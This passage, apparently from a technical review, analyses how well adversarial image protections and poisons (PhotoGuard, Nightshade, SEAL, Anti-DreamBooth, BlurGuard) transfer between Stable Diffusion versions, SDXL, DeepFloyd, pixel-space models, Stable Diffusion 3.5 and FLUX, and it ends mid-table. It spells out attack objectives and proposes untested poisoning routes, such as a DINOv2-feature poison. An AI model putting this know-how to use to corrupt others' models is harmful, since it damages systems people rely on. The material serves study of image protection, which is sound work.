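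Most of the protections work almost as well on Stable Diffusion 2.1 as on 1.5. PhotoGuard, which never uses the denoiser, reduces the face score by 58 percent on both versions. Only ACE becomes much weaker, perhaps because it depends more on the surrogate's denoiser.

On SDXL, all five earlier methods fail. Their scores are slightly higher than the score for unprotected photos, but with ten people per score that difference is probably chance. The new method still has some effect, but much less than on 2.1. Its SDXL score of 0.461 is higher than the 0.406 that 1.5 reached with unprotected photos. SDXL learns faces so well that fine-tuning it on the best-protected photos in this test may produce a closer likeness than fine-tuning 1.5 on unprotected ones.

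That last comparison is only rough, because the training recipes differed. Park and colleagues trained SDXL for 500 steps and the other two models for 300. On 2.1 and SDXL, they also used a different made-up word for the person, "ohwx" instead of "sks", because the larger text encoders associate "sks" with a rifle. The percentages are more reliable, since each compares protected and clean photos under the same recipe.

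PhotoGuard's failure is hard to reconcile with Nightshade, another encoder attack, whose poisons made on Stable Diffusion 2 succeeded 78 percent of the time on SDXL. Nightshade used 200 pictures per concept, all shifted in the same direction, while the PhotoGuard experiment used four per person. A small shift left in each latent might add up over 200 pictures, but neither experiment tested this.

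### Versions 1 and 2 in both directions

Early evidence suggested that attacks transferred from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.1 but not from 2.1 to 1.5. The 2023 editing experiment also included denoiser attacks, with a budget of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale (about 25/255). Perturbations from 1.5 lowered the CLIP score on 2.1 from 32.03 to 28.48, almost as far as 2.1's own perturbations did (27.98). Perturbations from 2.1 lowered the score on 1.5 only from 34.74 to 33.94, which was hardly better than random noise (34.18), while 1.5's own perturbations lowered it to 29.89. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* concluded that version 2 had inherited the weaknesses of version 1 and added new ones.

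Chen, Dong and Xie (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks against Latent Diffusion Model*, suggest that the problem lies in using 2.1 as the surrogate. They call a model smooth if its gradient changes little when the picture changes a little. On a model that is not smooth, the direction that raises the error for one picture may not raise it for a slightly different one, and is less likely to work on another model. They derived a lower bound on the chance of transfer that rises as the surrogate gets smoother and as the two models' gradients become more alike.

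To estimate smoothness, they measured the average size of the denoiser's gradients at each noise level. The gradients of 1.4 and 1.5 were smaller at high noise levels, and 2.1's were much larger than either. They therefore expected perturbations made on 2.1 to be relatively weak. This expectation fits the 2023 result, including the encoder attacks, which worked equally well in both directions because they don't use the denoiser.

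Two later fine-tuning protections do transfer from 2.1 to 1.5. In *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (Devulapally, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a small network alters the latent after it has been turned into noise, and a diffusion model then denoises it in a few steps into a picture that looks like the original. The network is trained to make pictures that a personalization method cannot learn from. The paper tests this by fine-tuning models on pictures of objects with Textual Inversion, which teaches the model a new word and leaves its other weights unchanged. Lower similarity to the original object means better protection.

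| Protection made on | Similarity on 1.5 | Similarity on 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 2.1 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The protection made on 2.1 did better on both targets, the opposite of the 2023 pattern. The table has no score for unprotected pictures, so it is unclear how much either version protects, and some image-quality measures favor the other protection. But the two protections can still be compared on the same target, and that comparison doesn't suggest that 2.1 is a poor surrogate. Devulapally and colleagues used the denoiser of 2.1, so Chen, Dong and Xie's explanation must be incomplete. The tasks also differ, and Chen and colleagues report that perturbations that spoil edits well may do poorly against fine-tuning.

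The second case, SEAL, is simpler because it attacks only the encoder. *Location Matters* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced it as a protection against fine-tuning. It changes only 5 percent of a photo's pixels, or 13,107 in a 512-by-512 picture, each by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

SEAL exploits a detail of Stable Diffusion's encoder. For every number in the latent, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance, and the training program draws the actual value at random from that range. The variance is normally small, so the latent is nearly fixed. SEAL searches for changes that make the total variance as large as possible:

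maximise σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²

The latent that the denoiser receives then contains a lot of random noise. The search also chooses which pixels to change and avoids clustering them around the eyes, nose and mouth, where people would notice them. Identity similarity after fine-tuning was 0.07 with the chosen pixels, but 0.68 when Yang and colleagues picked the 5 percent of pixels at random.

On 2.1, the model used to compute the perturbation, 97 percent of the generated pictures had no detectable face. On 1.5, 99 percent had none, and identity similarity was 0.03, compared with 0.07 on 2.1. Transfer from 2.1 to 1.5 is therefore easy for an attack that depends only on the encoder. The protection also resists dilution better than Anti-DreamBooth did. With one protected photo in four, 33 percent of the pictures still had no detectable face, compared with 8 percent for Anti-DreamBooth in Le and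 colleagues' experiment. This matters for poisoning, although the dilution test covered only the surrogate, 2.1.

### What still works on SDXL

The 30 percent that survived on SDXL in Park, Kang and Ahn's test could come from their loss function, how they trained their generator, or a more visible perturbation.

Their loss works on the denoiser's error, r = estimated noise − actual noise. When someone fine-tunes a model, the update to its weights depends on this error and on which weights are being adjusted. The protector doesn't know the second part, so the loss concentrates on the first. It picks one target image, computes that image's average error r* on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and pushes the error of every protected photo in that direction:

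maximise (r · r*) / ‖r*‖ over d, with |dᵢ| ≤ 12/255

The dot product measures how far r extends along r*. A more obvious choice would be to make r equal to r* by minimising the squared distance between them, but that distance expands into three terms:

‖r − r*‖² = ‖r‖² − 2(r · r*) + ‖r*‖²

The first term is the training loss of the person doing the fine-tuning, so minimising the distance partly helps them by making the photo easier for the model to denoise. Suppose errors had only two components, and the target's error was (2, 0) and a photo's error was (1, 3). Exact matching would move the photo's error to (2, 0), shrinking its length from about 3.2 to 2. Under the new loss, only the first component counts, so the perturbation can push the error to (5, 3), and pushing it further would improve the loss more.

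The difference is large on version 1.5. With a budget of 12/255, exact matching reduced the average length of the error from 40.5 to 33.2, and the face score fell only from 0.406 to 0.360. The new loss raised the length to 52.1 and cut the score to 0.069. A large error alone isn't enough to lower the score this much. When Park and colleagues increased the error in no particular direction, its length reached 57.4 but the face score was still 0.346.

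A shared direction helps because the model learns to correct the errors in the photos during fine-tuning, and later applies the same correction to the pictures it generates. If all the photos have the same error, the model acquires one consistent bias, whereas corrections for different errors partly cancel out. This is close to Shan's argument for giving Nightshade's poisons similar anchors.

However, it is unclear why the loss should help on SDXL. The direction r* comes from the latents and denoiser of 1.5. SDXL's retrained autoencoder produces different latent values, so r* has no obvious meaning in SDXL's latent space.

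The generator's training may explain more. Park and colleagues trained a network of 36 million parameters that produces a perturbation in about a second, instead of running a separate search for each photo. The network first learned to imitate 10,000 perturbations found by projected gradient descent, and then trained on the loss directly. In that second stage, they randomly compressed, resized or added noise to many of the protected pictures before scoring them, so the network learned perturbations that survive these changes. Such perturbations probably rely on coarser patterns, which another encoder may be more likely to respond to.

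The SDXL test doesn't include a generator trained without this hardening or the perturbations that the generator learned to imitate. Testing either one would show whether the loss is enough to explain the result.

The perturbation is also fairly visible. Its LPIPS distance from the clean face photos averages 0.244, compared with 0.174 to 0.240 for the nine other methods in the main comparison. Nightshade's limit was 0.07. LPIPS values from different setups are not exactly comparable, but the gap is wide enough that a poisoner who kept to Nightshade's limit should expect less than 30 percent.

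SEAL, with an LPIPS distance of about 0.07, is closer to that limit, and its result on SDXL was mixed. The detector found no face in 69 percent of the pictures, but identity similarity averaged 0.56 in the rest. Yang and colleagues say that none of the models they tried ever faithfully reconstructs the person's identity, but their SDXL results don't support this. They generated 32 pictures per person and prompt, so about ten in each set would show a face, with that average similarity.

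Stable Diffusion 2.1 fine-tuned on clean photos from the same dataset scores 0.71 on the same similarity measure, so the SDXL faces kept about four fifths of that likeness. Two competing protections scored 0.51 and 0.59 on 2.1, and Yang and colleagues say protections of that kind cause negligible identity disruption.

A score for SDXL fine-tuned on clean photos is missing, and it could make SEAL's effect look stronger or weaker. If nearly all pictures from such a model show a face, then SEAL removed more than two thirds of the faces, a stronger effect on SDXL than in Park, Kang and Ahn's test. But the prompt contained "sks", which Park and colleagues avoided because SDXL tends to link it to a rifle, so some pictures might have lacked a face anyway. Yang and colleagues also write that they resized all images to 512 pixels for fine-tuning. If this includes SDXL, the model trained on images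 at half its normal width and height, which could spoil faces by itself.

The fine-tuning method also matters. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, switching from DreamBooth to LoRA raised identity similarity from 0.07 to 0.26.

Editing protection provides a third result, from the posterior collapse attack of Guo, Lei and colleagues. It is also an encoder attack on version 1.5, and it uses only 3.39 percent of the model's parameters. Like SEAL it targets the encoder's means μ and variances σ², but it pushes them towards zero:

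minimise ½ · Σ [(σᵢ² + μᵢ²)/v − 1 + ln(v/σᵢ²)] over d, with v = 0.00000001

Because v is so small, the first term dominates, and the search shrinks every mean and variance it can. If it succeeded completely, all pictures would have the same empty latent, and an editing model would have no information about the original.

Guo and colleagues tested transfer on 100 images, with Stable Diffusion 2.0 at 768 pixels and SDXL at 1,024. Their attack scored 1.0, the highest possible value, on all five measures of damage. But they plotted the results as min-max normalised scores:

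normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

After normalisation, the best of the five methods always scores 1 and the worst 0, however small the gap between them. On version 1.5 with an empty prompt, the LPIPS distance between edits of clean pictures and edits of protected ones was 0.617 for the new attack, 0.563 for PhotoGuard and 0.501 for the weakest method. These become 1, 0.53 and 0, although the weakest method still changed the edits a great deal. If the distances on SDXL had ranged only from 0.501 to 0.505, the best and worst methods would still score 1 and 0.

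The scores are therefore useful only for ranking the methods. PhotoGuard and Mist, which also attack the encoder directly, came next, and the two methods that work through the denoiser came last. This fits the idea that encoder attacks transfer better. But PhotoGuard had no effect on SDXL in the face experiment, so a method that ranks second in an editing test can still fail to protect against fine-tuning.

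### The pictures also changed size

The SDXL results in Park, Kang and Ahn's table don't establish whether the retrained autoencoder alone defeats perturbations made on the old one, because their training script also enlarged every protected photo from 512 to 1,024 pixels per side. It used Lanczos interpolation, a standard smooth resizing method. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 received the photos at their original size.

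Resizing alone can make a perturbation ineffective, even on the model it was made against. On version 1.5, PhotoGuard lowered the face score to 0.172. When Park and colleagues shrank the protected photos to half size and then restored them to full size, the score was 0.404, about the same as for unprotected photos (0.415). The same kind of treatment raised SEAL's identity similarity on 2.1 from 0.09 to 0.67, the level of clean photos. In the 2023 editing experiment, randomly resizing and padding the pictures raised the CLIP score under a denoiser attack from 29.89 to 33.84, compared with 34.74 for clean pictures.

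These tests are only indirect evidence about SDXL, because halving a picture destroys fine detail and enlarging it does not. Enlarging can still break an encoder attack, because the encoder receives the same pattern at twice the scale. Suppose the toy encoder from earlier, which takes a weighted sum of pixels, has weights that alternate along a row: +, −, +, −. The best perturbation alternates in the same way, so every pixel pushes the latent in the same direction. Doubling the picture's size turns the perturbation into +, +, −, −, which matches the signs of only half the weights. The pushes cancel, so the latent does not move and the attack fails even though the encoder is unchanged.

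Real encoders respond to patterns at several scales, so the loss would rarely be total. But PhotoGuard's 58 percent loss between 2.1 and SDXL could come from the enlargement, the retrained encoder, or both. The hardened generator's advantage on SDXL is also ambiguous, since its training included resizing.

A researcher could separate the effects of enlargement and retraining with little compute and no training. They would run the protected and clean photos through the original encoder and SDXL's encoder, each at 512 and 1,024 pixels, and measure how far the perturbation moves the latent in each case, compared with random noise of the same strength. The original encoder at 1,024 pixels would show the effect of enlargement alone, and SDXL's encoder at 512 would show the effect of retraining alone.

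A moved latent doesn't guarantee that a model will learn something wrong, so a second test should include training. An attacker would compute one set of perturbations on the original encoder and another on SDXL's, both at 1,024 pixels to avoid resizing, and fine-tune SDXL on each. The target, text encoders and training recipe stay the same, so any difference in the results comes from the surrogate encoder. The second set also shows how much protection four photos per person can give when the perturbation is computed on SDXL's own encoder, a case missing from Park, Kang and Ahn's table.

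The best test of how the autoencoder affects poisoning would train two latent diffusion models from scratch with the same captioned pictures, poisons and text encoder, changing only the autoencoder. The same denoiser design would fit both models, because SDXL's autoencoder has the same architecture as the original and produces latents of the same shape. The obstacle is the cost of training from scratch.

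### Changing only the autoencoder

The closest existing experiment is a countermeasure, *CAT* (contrastive adversarial training), in which Peng and colleagues set out to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 2.1 on protected photos. They had already found that the denoiser learns distorted latents accurately, so they adapted the autoencoder instead.

They added small trainable layers to the encoder E and the decoder D and trained only those layers, for 1,000 steps, to reproduce the protected photos x:

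minimise ‖D(E(x)) − x‖²

The trainer doesn't need clean copies. A protected photo x normally comes out of the autoencoder badly distorted, and the only way to reduce the loss is to stop the encoder and decoder from magnifying the faint perturbation, which remains in x. Afterwards the photo's latent is much closer to the clean photo's, and fine-tuning continues as usual on the adapted latents.

The table shows some of their results for DreamBooth fine-tuning on CelebA-HQ faces. The face score again combines face detection and identity similarity, but here the trainer wants it to be high.

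| Protection | Original autoencoder | Both halves adapted | Encoder only | Decoder only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mist | 0.160 | 0.572 | 0.501 | 0.152 |
| AdvDM | 0.340 | 0.643 | 0.529 | 0.344 |
| Glaze | 0.363 | 0.610 | 0.577 | 0.398 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.471 | 0.662 | 0.597 | 0.489 |

Adapting the encoder undoes most of the protection, including for AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth, whose perturbations were computed to raise the denoiser's error. The table has no row for clean photos, but in SEAL's tests, Stable Diffusion 2.1 fine-tuned on clean CelebA-HQ photos reached identity similarities of 0.71 and 0.47 on the same two prompts (0.59 on average), and nearly every generated picture had a detectable face. The people and training settings differ, but the adapted models seem to learn faces about as well as they would from unprotected photos.

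Adapting only the decoder makes little difference to how well protections work. This helps explain why protections made on 1.5 still work on 2.1, since the developers of version 2 trained the decoder further and left the encoder unchanged.

This experiment kept the denoiser, text encoder and picture size the same, so it isolates the effect of the autoencoder, which the SDXL tests don't. It shows that changing the encoder's weights can be enough to defeat perturbations made against the original encoder. But the new weights came from training on the protected photos, so they were fitted to resist those perturbations. SDXL's encoder was not trained that way, and the perturbations might work better against an independently retrained encoder.

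Someone who fine-tunes on a dozen suspicious photos can adapt the autoencoder to all of them in 1,000 steps, but a company that trains a base model on hundreds of millions of scraped pictures doesn't know which are poisoned. It could still minimise the same loss on the whole collection, but the poisons would be a tiny share and would have little influence on the new weights. Peng and colleagues did not test mixtures of clean and protected photos, so it is unknown what share of the pictures must be protected for the adaptation to work.

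## DeepFloyd: a model with no autoencoder

An adapted encoder can undo a perturbation, so a model with no encoder at all should be an even harder target for poisons made on Stable Diffusion. DeepFloyd IF, which Stability AI released in 2023, is such a model and one of the four in the Nightshade study.

DeepFloyd adds noise directly to pixels and draws a picture in three stages. Stage I turns the prompt into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, stage II enlarges it to 256 by 256, and stage III enlarges it to 1,024 by 1,024. When stage I trains on the dog photo, the training program shrinks the photo to 64 pixels per side and mixes in noise by the same formula as in latent diffusion, with the photo in place of its latent. There is no encoder to enlarge the attacker's change before it reaches the denoiser. Pixel-space models usually store colours on a scale from −1 to 1, where a budget of 16/255 lets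 the attacker change each value by at most about 0.125. The value aₜ sets how much of the photo remains after noise is added. At aₜ = 0.5, the photo and the noise have equal weight, and a typical noise value is eight times the largest change the attacker can make. At aₜ = 0.98, the two are about the same size, but the dog is already clearly visible at such low noise levels and the denoiser only has to restore fine texture.

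### Attacks computed on DeepFloyd itself

Xue and Chen gave the attacker the easiest conditions by computing each perturbation on the same model that later edited the picture. They tested three latent models: Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, and DiT-XL/2, whose denoiser is a transformer. They also tested three pixel-space models: Guided Diffusion, a 256-pixel model of ImageNet photos, and stages I and II of DeepFloyd. They used 400 anime pictures, artworks, landscapes and portraits for Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd, and ImageNet photos for DiT-XL/2 and Guided Diffusion.

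They ran the ordinary denoiser attack with budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. On a pixel-space model, this attack adds noise to the perturbed picture instead of its latent. They then edited the pictures with SDEdit, which adds noise to a picture and has the model remove it, and scored the edits with FID, LPIPS, SSIM (structural similarity) and a CLIP-based measure of likeness to the original. Higher numbers in the table mean worse edits.

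| Model | Works in | FID, clean | FID, 4/255 | FID, 8/255 | FID, 16/255 | LPIPS, clean | LPIPS, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | latents | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latents | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| DiT-XL/2 | latents | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
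| DeepFloyd stage I | pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| DeepFloyd stage II | pixels | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

With a perturbation budget of 16/255, FID rises by 181 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, by 2 on DeepFloyd's stage I and by 1 on stage II. Even the smallest budget damages Stable Diffusion far more than the largest damages any pixel-space model. DiT-XL/2 is also vulnerable, so DeepFloyd's resistance doesn't seem to come from its type of denoiser.

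Both DeepFloyd rows have weaknesses. Stage I's edits of clean pictures already have an FID of 186, which leaves less room for a perturbation to make them worse, although LPIPS hardly changed either. In stage II, Xue and Chen perturbed only the 256-pixel picture and left its 64-pixel guide clean, and the guide may have helped the model recover. Guided Diffusion has no such guide, and its FID rose by only 1. Its structural similarity did fall, from 0.66 to 0.57, but that could be because some of the perturbation survived the edit.

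Xue and Chen also tried two stronger attacks on pixel-space models. One pushes the result of the whole editing process towards a chosen picture, and the other steers the denoiser's output. Both failed, though the evidence is example pictures without scores.

### What the encoder adds

Xue and Chen attribute the difference to the image encoder, which Xue and colleagues had found to enlarge changes tenfold. That figure compares the largest change in any latent value with the largest change in any pixel, so a typical latent value may change by less. If the 0.125 from the earlier example grew tenfold, it would be 1.25, larger than the noise at aₜ = 0.5.

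In the same study, Xue and colleagues also passed protected pictures through the encoder and then the decoder, without the denoiser. The results had much the same blurring, colourful patterns or traces of the target image as the finished edits, so most of the damage was already in the latent.

Xue and Chen add that a pixel-space denoiser has learned to cope with random noise at every level, so a small extra disturbance will not easily fool it. This part of the explanation is weaker on its own, because noise does not hide a pattern that spans many pixels. If an attacker adds 0.125 to half the pixels in a 100-pixel patch and subtracts 0.125 from the rest, a network that sums the patch with matching signs gets 12.5 from the perturbation, while noise with a standard deviation of 1 typically contributes about 10. The pattern is detectable, so an attack fails only if the denoiser does not respond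 to it, which depends on the denoiser's weights and on how the attacker searches.

### Nightshade reports the opposite

In the Nightshade transfer test, 200 poisons made on another model had a success rate of 79 to 90 percent on DeepFloyd. Poisons made on DeepFloyd had a success rate of 80 to 87 percent on the three latent models. These figures are very surprising if pixel-space models resist even perturbations computed on them. Neither paper cites the other, so the explanations below do not come from either paper.

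The most obvious difference is that Xue and Chen only edited pictures with finished models, whereas Shan and colleagues trained models on them. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, so a signal too weak to spoil one edit might add up over 200 pictures. But a latent model trains to reproduce the poisoned latent, which resembles a cat's, while DeepFloyd trains to reproduce the poisoned pixels, which show a dog with a faint pattern over it. Even if DeepFloyd learned those pictures perfectly, it would draw dogs with a faint pattern.

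Shan and colleagues' test of mislabelled pictures makes this harder to explain. The models they updated, including DeepFloyd, needed 750 such pictures to reach a success rate of 85 percent and 1,000 to exceed 90 percent. But 200 slightly altered dog photos made on SDXL reached 90 percent on DeepFloyd. The more uniform anchors could explain some of that advantage in a latent model, although in DeepFloyd they appear in the training pixels only as a faint trace.

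Another possibility is that the poisons damaged DeepFloyd's ability to draw dogs without teaching it to draw cats instead. That damage alone would be enough for a high score from CLIP. Shan and colleagues show a wrong association forming in Stable Diffusion 2, where after 200 poisons the image regions the model linked to "hat" took the shape of a banana, the destination concept. Shan and colleagues don't show these regions for DeepFloyd. But Xue and Chen tried and failed to cause such damage, so this explanation of the conflicting results also requires training to have an effect that editing doesn't.

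Nightshade's perturbation depends on F, the surrogate's "image feature extractor". Shan and colleagues describe such extractors as trained to reconstruct pictures, which fits an autoencoder but not DeepFloyd. They don't say what F was for DeepFloyd or which of its stages they used.

There are at least three candidates for F:

- It could be the pixels themselves. The search would then blend a faint cat into the dog photo, with no reason to expect a large effect on SDXL's encoder.
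- It could be an inner layer of DeepFloyd's denoiser, but there is no evidence that such a perturbation carries over to an image encoder.
- It could be a separate network, such as an autoencoder borrowed from a latent model. This would explain why poisons "made on DeepFloyd" work on Stable Diffusion and SDXL, since DeepFloyd would have supplied only the anchors and the caption ranking.

Even the last candidate explanation would resolve only half of the conflict. When DeepFloyd is the target, it trains on pixels no matter what the attacker used as F, so the 79 to 90 percent would still be unexplained.

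Nightshade's changes are also probably much fainter than the ones DeepFloyd withstood. Xue and colleagues measured LPIPS distances of about 0.43 to 0.46 for perturbations with a budget of 16/255, whereas Nightshade limits the distance to 0.07.

Image size widens the gap. Nightshade's photos are 512 pixels per side, so each pixel in stage I's 64×64 version averages an 8×8 block of original pixels. If a perturbation of ±16 changes sign at random from pixel to pixel, about ±2 is left after averaging. An LPIPS limit allows larger changes to single pixels than a budget of 16/255 does. A broad shift in colour would survive averaging, but nothing in the Nightshade objective favours one.

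Stage I also matters most, because stage II only enlarges the picture that stage I generated. Poisoning stage II alone would probably still produce a dog, but with odd fur. A success rate of 90 percent therefore suggests that stage I changed, or that stage II's output was too distorted for CLIP to recognise.

None of these explanations reconciles the two papers. Xue and Chen have the better-supported account of how a perturbation reaches a pixel-space denoiser, but they did not test poisoned training. Shan and colleagues tested it, but without the controls needed to explain their DeepFloyd results. They don't report whether DeepFloyd still draws the right concepts after an update on clean pictures only. The size of the update is unclear, since the main text gives 100,000 pictures and the appendix 50,000. Damage from the update alone can't fully explain the results, because the success rate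 on DeepFloyd varied with the surrogate, from 79 percent for LD-CC to 90 percent for SDXL.

A direct experiment would update DeepFloyd's stage I four times, each time with the same clean pictures and 200 extra ones:

- Nightshade poisons made on SDXL
- the same dog photos without the perturbation
- the same photos with random noise at an equal LPIPS distance
- the cat anchors themselves, with captions about dogs

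The researchers would then count pictures that show cats separately from pictures that show nothing recognisable. If the poisons did no more than the clean dog photos, the published figure would have to come from something other than the perturbation. If they produced cats, working in pixels would matter much less than Xue and Chen's results suggest. Stage I works on tiny pictures, so this should take far less compute than training LD-CC from scratch. An even quicker check would be to shrink the finished poisons to 64 pixels and measure how much of the perturbation remains.

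### Attacks designed for pixel-space models

Xue and colleagues named attacks on pixel-space models as future work in 2023. There was also an early hint that the denoiser's final error is a poor target. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* compared attacks on different parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Edits of clean pictures had a CLIP score of 34.74. Disturbing the encoder's output lowered the score only to 33.82, while disturbing the features inside the denoiser's convolutional blocks lowered it to 29.89. These perturbations still had to pass through the encoder, so the result doesn't show that the denoiser is vulnerable by itself.

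Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, applied the same idea to models without an encoder. They feed a clean and a perturbed picture, both with noise added, to two copies of the same denoiser and compare the features in its middle layer. The attack pushes the two sets of features apart, measured by the 2-Wasserstein distance. For a single feature that follows a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, this is

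W² = (μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)²

where μ′ and σ′ belong to the perturbed picture. The distance grows if the average response shifts or if the response becomes more or less variable. A second loss keeps the perturbed picture close to the original.

In one version, the search adjusts the picture's latent in Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder, which the target model never uses, and decodes it back to pixels. This makes the changes look more natural.

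The attack spoiled SDEdit edits on three 256-pixel models trained on churches, cats and celebrity faces, using 30 pictures for each. Ordinary denoiser attacks did less damage to the same models even with more visible perturbations, which supports Xue and Chen's finding. Cropping and heavy JPEG compression did not weaken the new attack. Perturbations made on the church model also transferred to a bedroom model, where they worked almost as well, but the two models are closely related and differ mainly in their training pictures. Shih and colleagues did not include DeepFloyd. The perturbed pictures look worse than those from attacks on latent models.

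So pixel-space denoisers do have weak points, and Xue and Chen's title, *Pixel is a Barrier*, is too strong as a general claim about editing. It is less clear that these weak points help a poisoner. Editing starts from the perturbed picture, so disturbing the denoiser's features ruins the edit. A model in training receives the same disturbed input, but its target is still a picture of a dog, so it may just learn to handle the disturbance. When a user later asks for a dog, generation starts from pure noise, which doesn't contain the perturbation.

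### Pixel-space models since 2025

DeepFloyd might have remained an isolated case. *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that latent models are still the norm for large text-to-image systems, including the FLUX family, but lists reasons to move away from them: compression loses fine detail, a good autoencoder takes a lot of compute to train, and decoding adds time.

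In *PixelDiT*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a text-to-image transformer directly on pixels at about 1,024 pixels per side. It scored 0.74 on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their prompts, which they describe as approaching the best latent models. On ImageNet at 256 pixels, its FID (lower is better) was 1.61, against 1.13 for the best latent model in their comparison. In June 2026, *PixelU* described the remaining advantage of latent models as "a slight edge". *Scale as a Modality* (2026), from November, calls single-stage pixel transformers competitive, and *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) surveys them.

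PixelDiT trains in one stage at 1,024 pixels, so it doesn't shrink the photo to 64 pixels as DeepFloyd does, and fine perturbations reach the denoiser intact. PixelU may weaken them in a different way from DeepFloyd. Its downsampling passes only coarse content to the main part of the network, while fine detail takes a shortcut to the later layers. A faint pixel pattern would mostly take the shortcut, where it could affect texture but probably not whether the model draws a dog or a cat.

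PixelDiT's training also gives attackers a new target. Yu and colleagues add a loss that pulls the denoiser's inner features towards those that DINOv2, a separate vision network with fixed weights, computes from the training picture. An attacker can download DINOv2 and search for a perturbation that gives a dog photo the DINOv2 features of a cat. Training on that photo would then pull the denoiser's inner features towards "cat", while the main loss still pulled its output towards the pixels of a dog. The main loss may well outweigh the added one, but no one appears to have tested this attack, or any other image poison, on the new pixel-space models.

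## Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX: transformer models with new autoencoders

Unlike pixel-space models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the FLUX models have image encoders that a perturbation can exploit, but these differ from the one attackers have worked with since Stable Diffusion 1.4. The denoiser, training objective and text encoders have also changed. An attacker needs to know whether perturbations made on the older models still work on the new ones, and whether perturbations computed on the new encoders work at all. Most of the evidence on both questions comes from research on protecting images from editing.

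### What the new models changed

*Copying as Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of two recent image editors, FLUX.1 Kontext (the editing version of FLUX.1) and Bria's FIBO-Edit. The table compares them with the older design, with latent sizes given for a 512 by 512 pixel image.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | FLUX.1 Kontext | FIBO-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 64 × 64 × 4 | 64 × 64 × 16 | 32 × 32 × 48 |
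| Numbers in the latent | 16,384 | 65,536 | 49,152 |
| Text encoder | CLIP | CLIP plus T5, a language model | SmolLM3, a language model |
| Denoiser | mostly convolutions | transformer | transformer |
| Denoiser estimates | the noise | the noise minus the latent | the noise minus the latent |

Suppose an attacker alters a dog photo so that Stable Diffusion encodes it as it would a cat photo. Stable Diffusion's encoding has 16,384 numbers and FLUX.1's has 65,536, so the position the attacker aimed for has no match in FLUX.1. The perturbation might still work on FLUX.1, because it is in the pixels and another encoder may respond to the same pixel patterns, but the attacker did not test for that when searching for the perturbation.

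The new training objective, flow matching, makes less difference to a poisoner. The training program mixes the latent z with noise ε in a straight line, and the denoiser learns the direction from one to the other:

zₜ = (1 − t) · z + t · ε

L = average of ‖(ε − z) − denoiser(zₜ, t, caption vectors)‖²

Suppose one number in a dog photo's latent is 0.2, a poison has raised it to 0.8, and the noise value is 1. At t = 0.5, the denoiser receives 0.9 instead of 0.6, and its training target is 0.2 instead of 0.8. The model learns the poisoned value as well as it would have learned the clean one, so flow matching does not protect against a latent that a poison has already changed.

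The denoiser changed more. FLUX.1 cuts its latent into patches of 2 by 2 positions, and each patch becomes a token, a list of numbers that the transformer handles as a unit. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels gives 1,024 image tokens, each covering 16 by 16 pixels, and the prompt becomes a series of text tokens. In every block of the transformer, each token gathers information from the others in proportion to its attention weights, which add up to 1. Image and text tokens influence each other, whereas in the older models the prompt influenced the picture but the picture did not alter the prompt's vectors. A denoiser attack computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the gradients of a network that has no counterpart in FLUX.

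The new text encoders could also change which captions Nightshade picks, because T5 might rank captions differently from CLIP. A plain caption such as "a dog portrait" would probably rank high with either.

### Perturbations from Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the new models

In *BlurGuard*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) made protections against editing on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested them on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, the open version of FLUX.1. Their own method, also called BlurGuard, is based on the observation that most perturbations consist of very fine patterns, which JPEG compression and similar treatments easily remove because natural pictures contain little such detail. BlurGuard divides the picture into regions, such as the dog and the grass, and blurs the perturbation by a different amount in each. It first chooses amounts that roughly preserve the picture's original balance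 of coarse and fine detail. Then it searches for the perturbation with PhotoGuard's encoder attack, which here pushes the latent towards zero.

The test used 80 ImageNet pictures of animals and objects, each with an editing prompt, and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Kim and colleagues compared the edit of each protected picture with the edit of its clean original. Before editing, they put the protected pictures through seven treatments that remove perturbations, including JPEG compression and several diffusion-based cleaners, and reported the lowest remaining damage. Higher FID, higher LPIPS and lower SSIM mean more damage. The two tables compare perturbations made on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with perturbations made on the target model. SDS is the score distillation method of Xue and colleagues.

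**Edits by Stable Diffusion 3.5**

| Method | FID, made on 1.4 | FID, made on 3.5 | LPIPS, made on 1.4 | LPIPS, made on 3.5 | SSIM, made on 1.4 | SSIM, made on 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 112.6 | 121.6 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| AdvDM | 98.3 | 116.4 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Mist | 120.2 | 118.9 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| SDS | 102.1 | 119.2 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
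| BlurGuard | 117.7 | 125.3 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

**Edits by FLUX.1-dev**

| Method | FID, made on 1.4 | FID, made on FLUX.1 | LPIPS, made on 1.4 | LPIPS, made on FLUX.1 | SSIM, made on 1.4 | SSIM, made on FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
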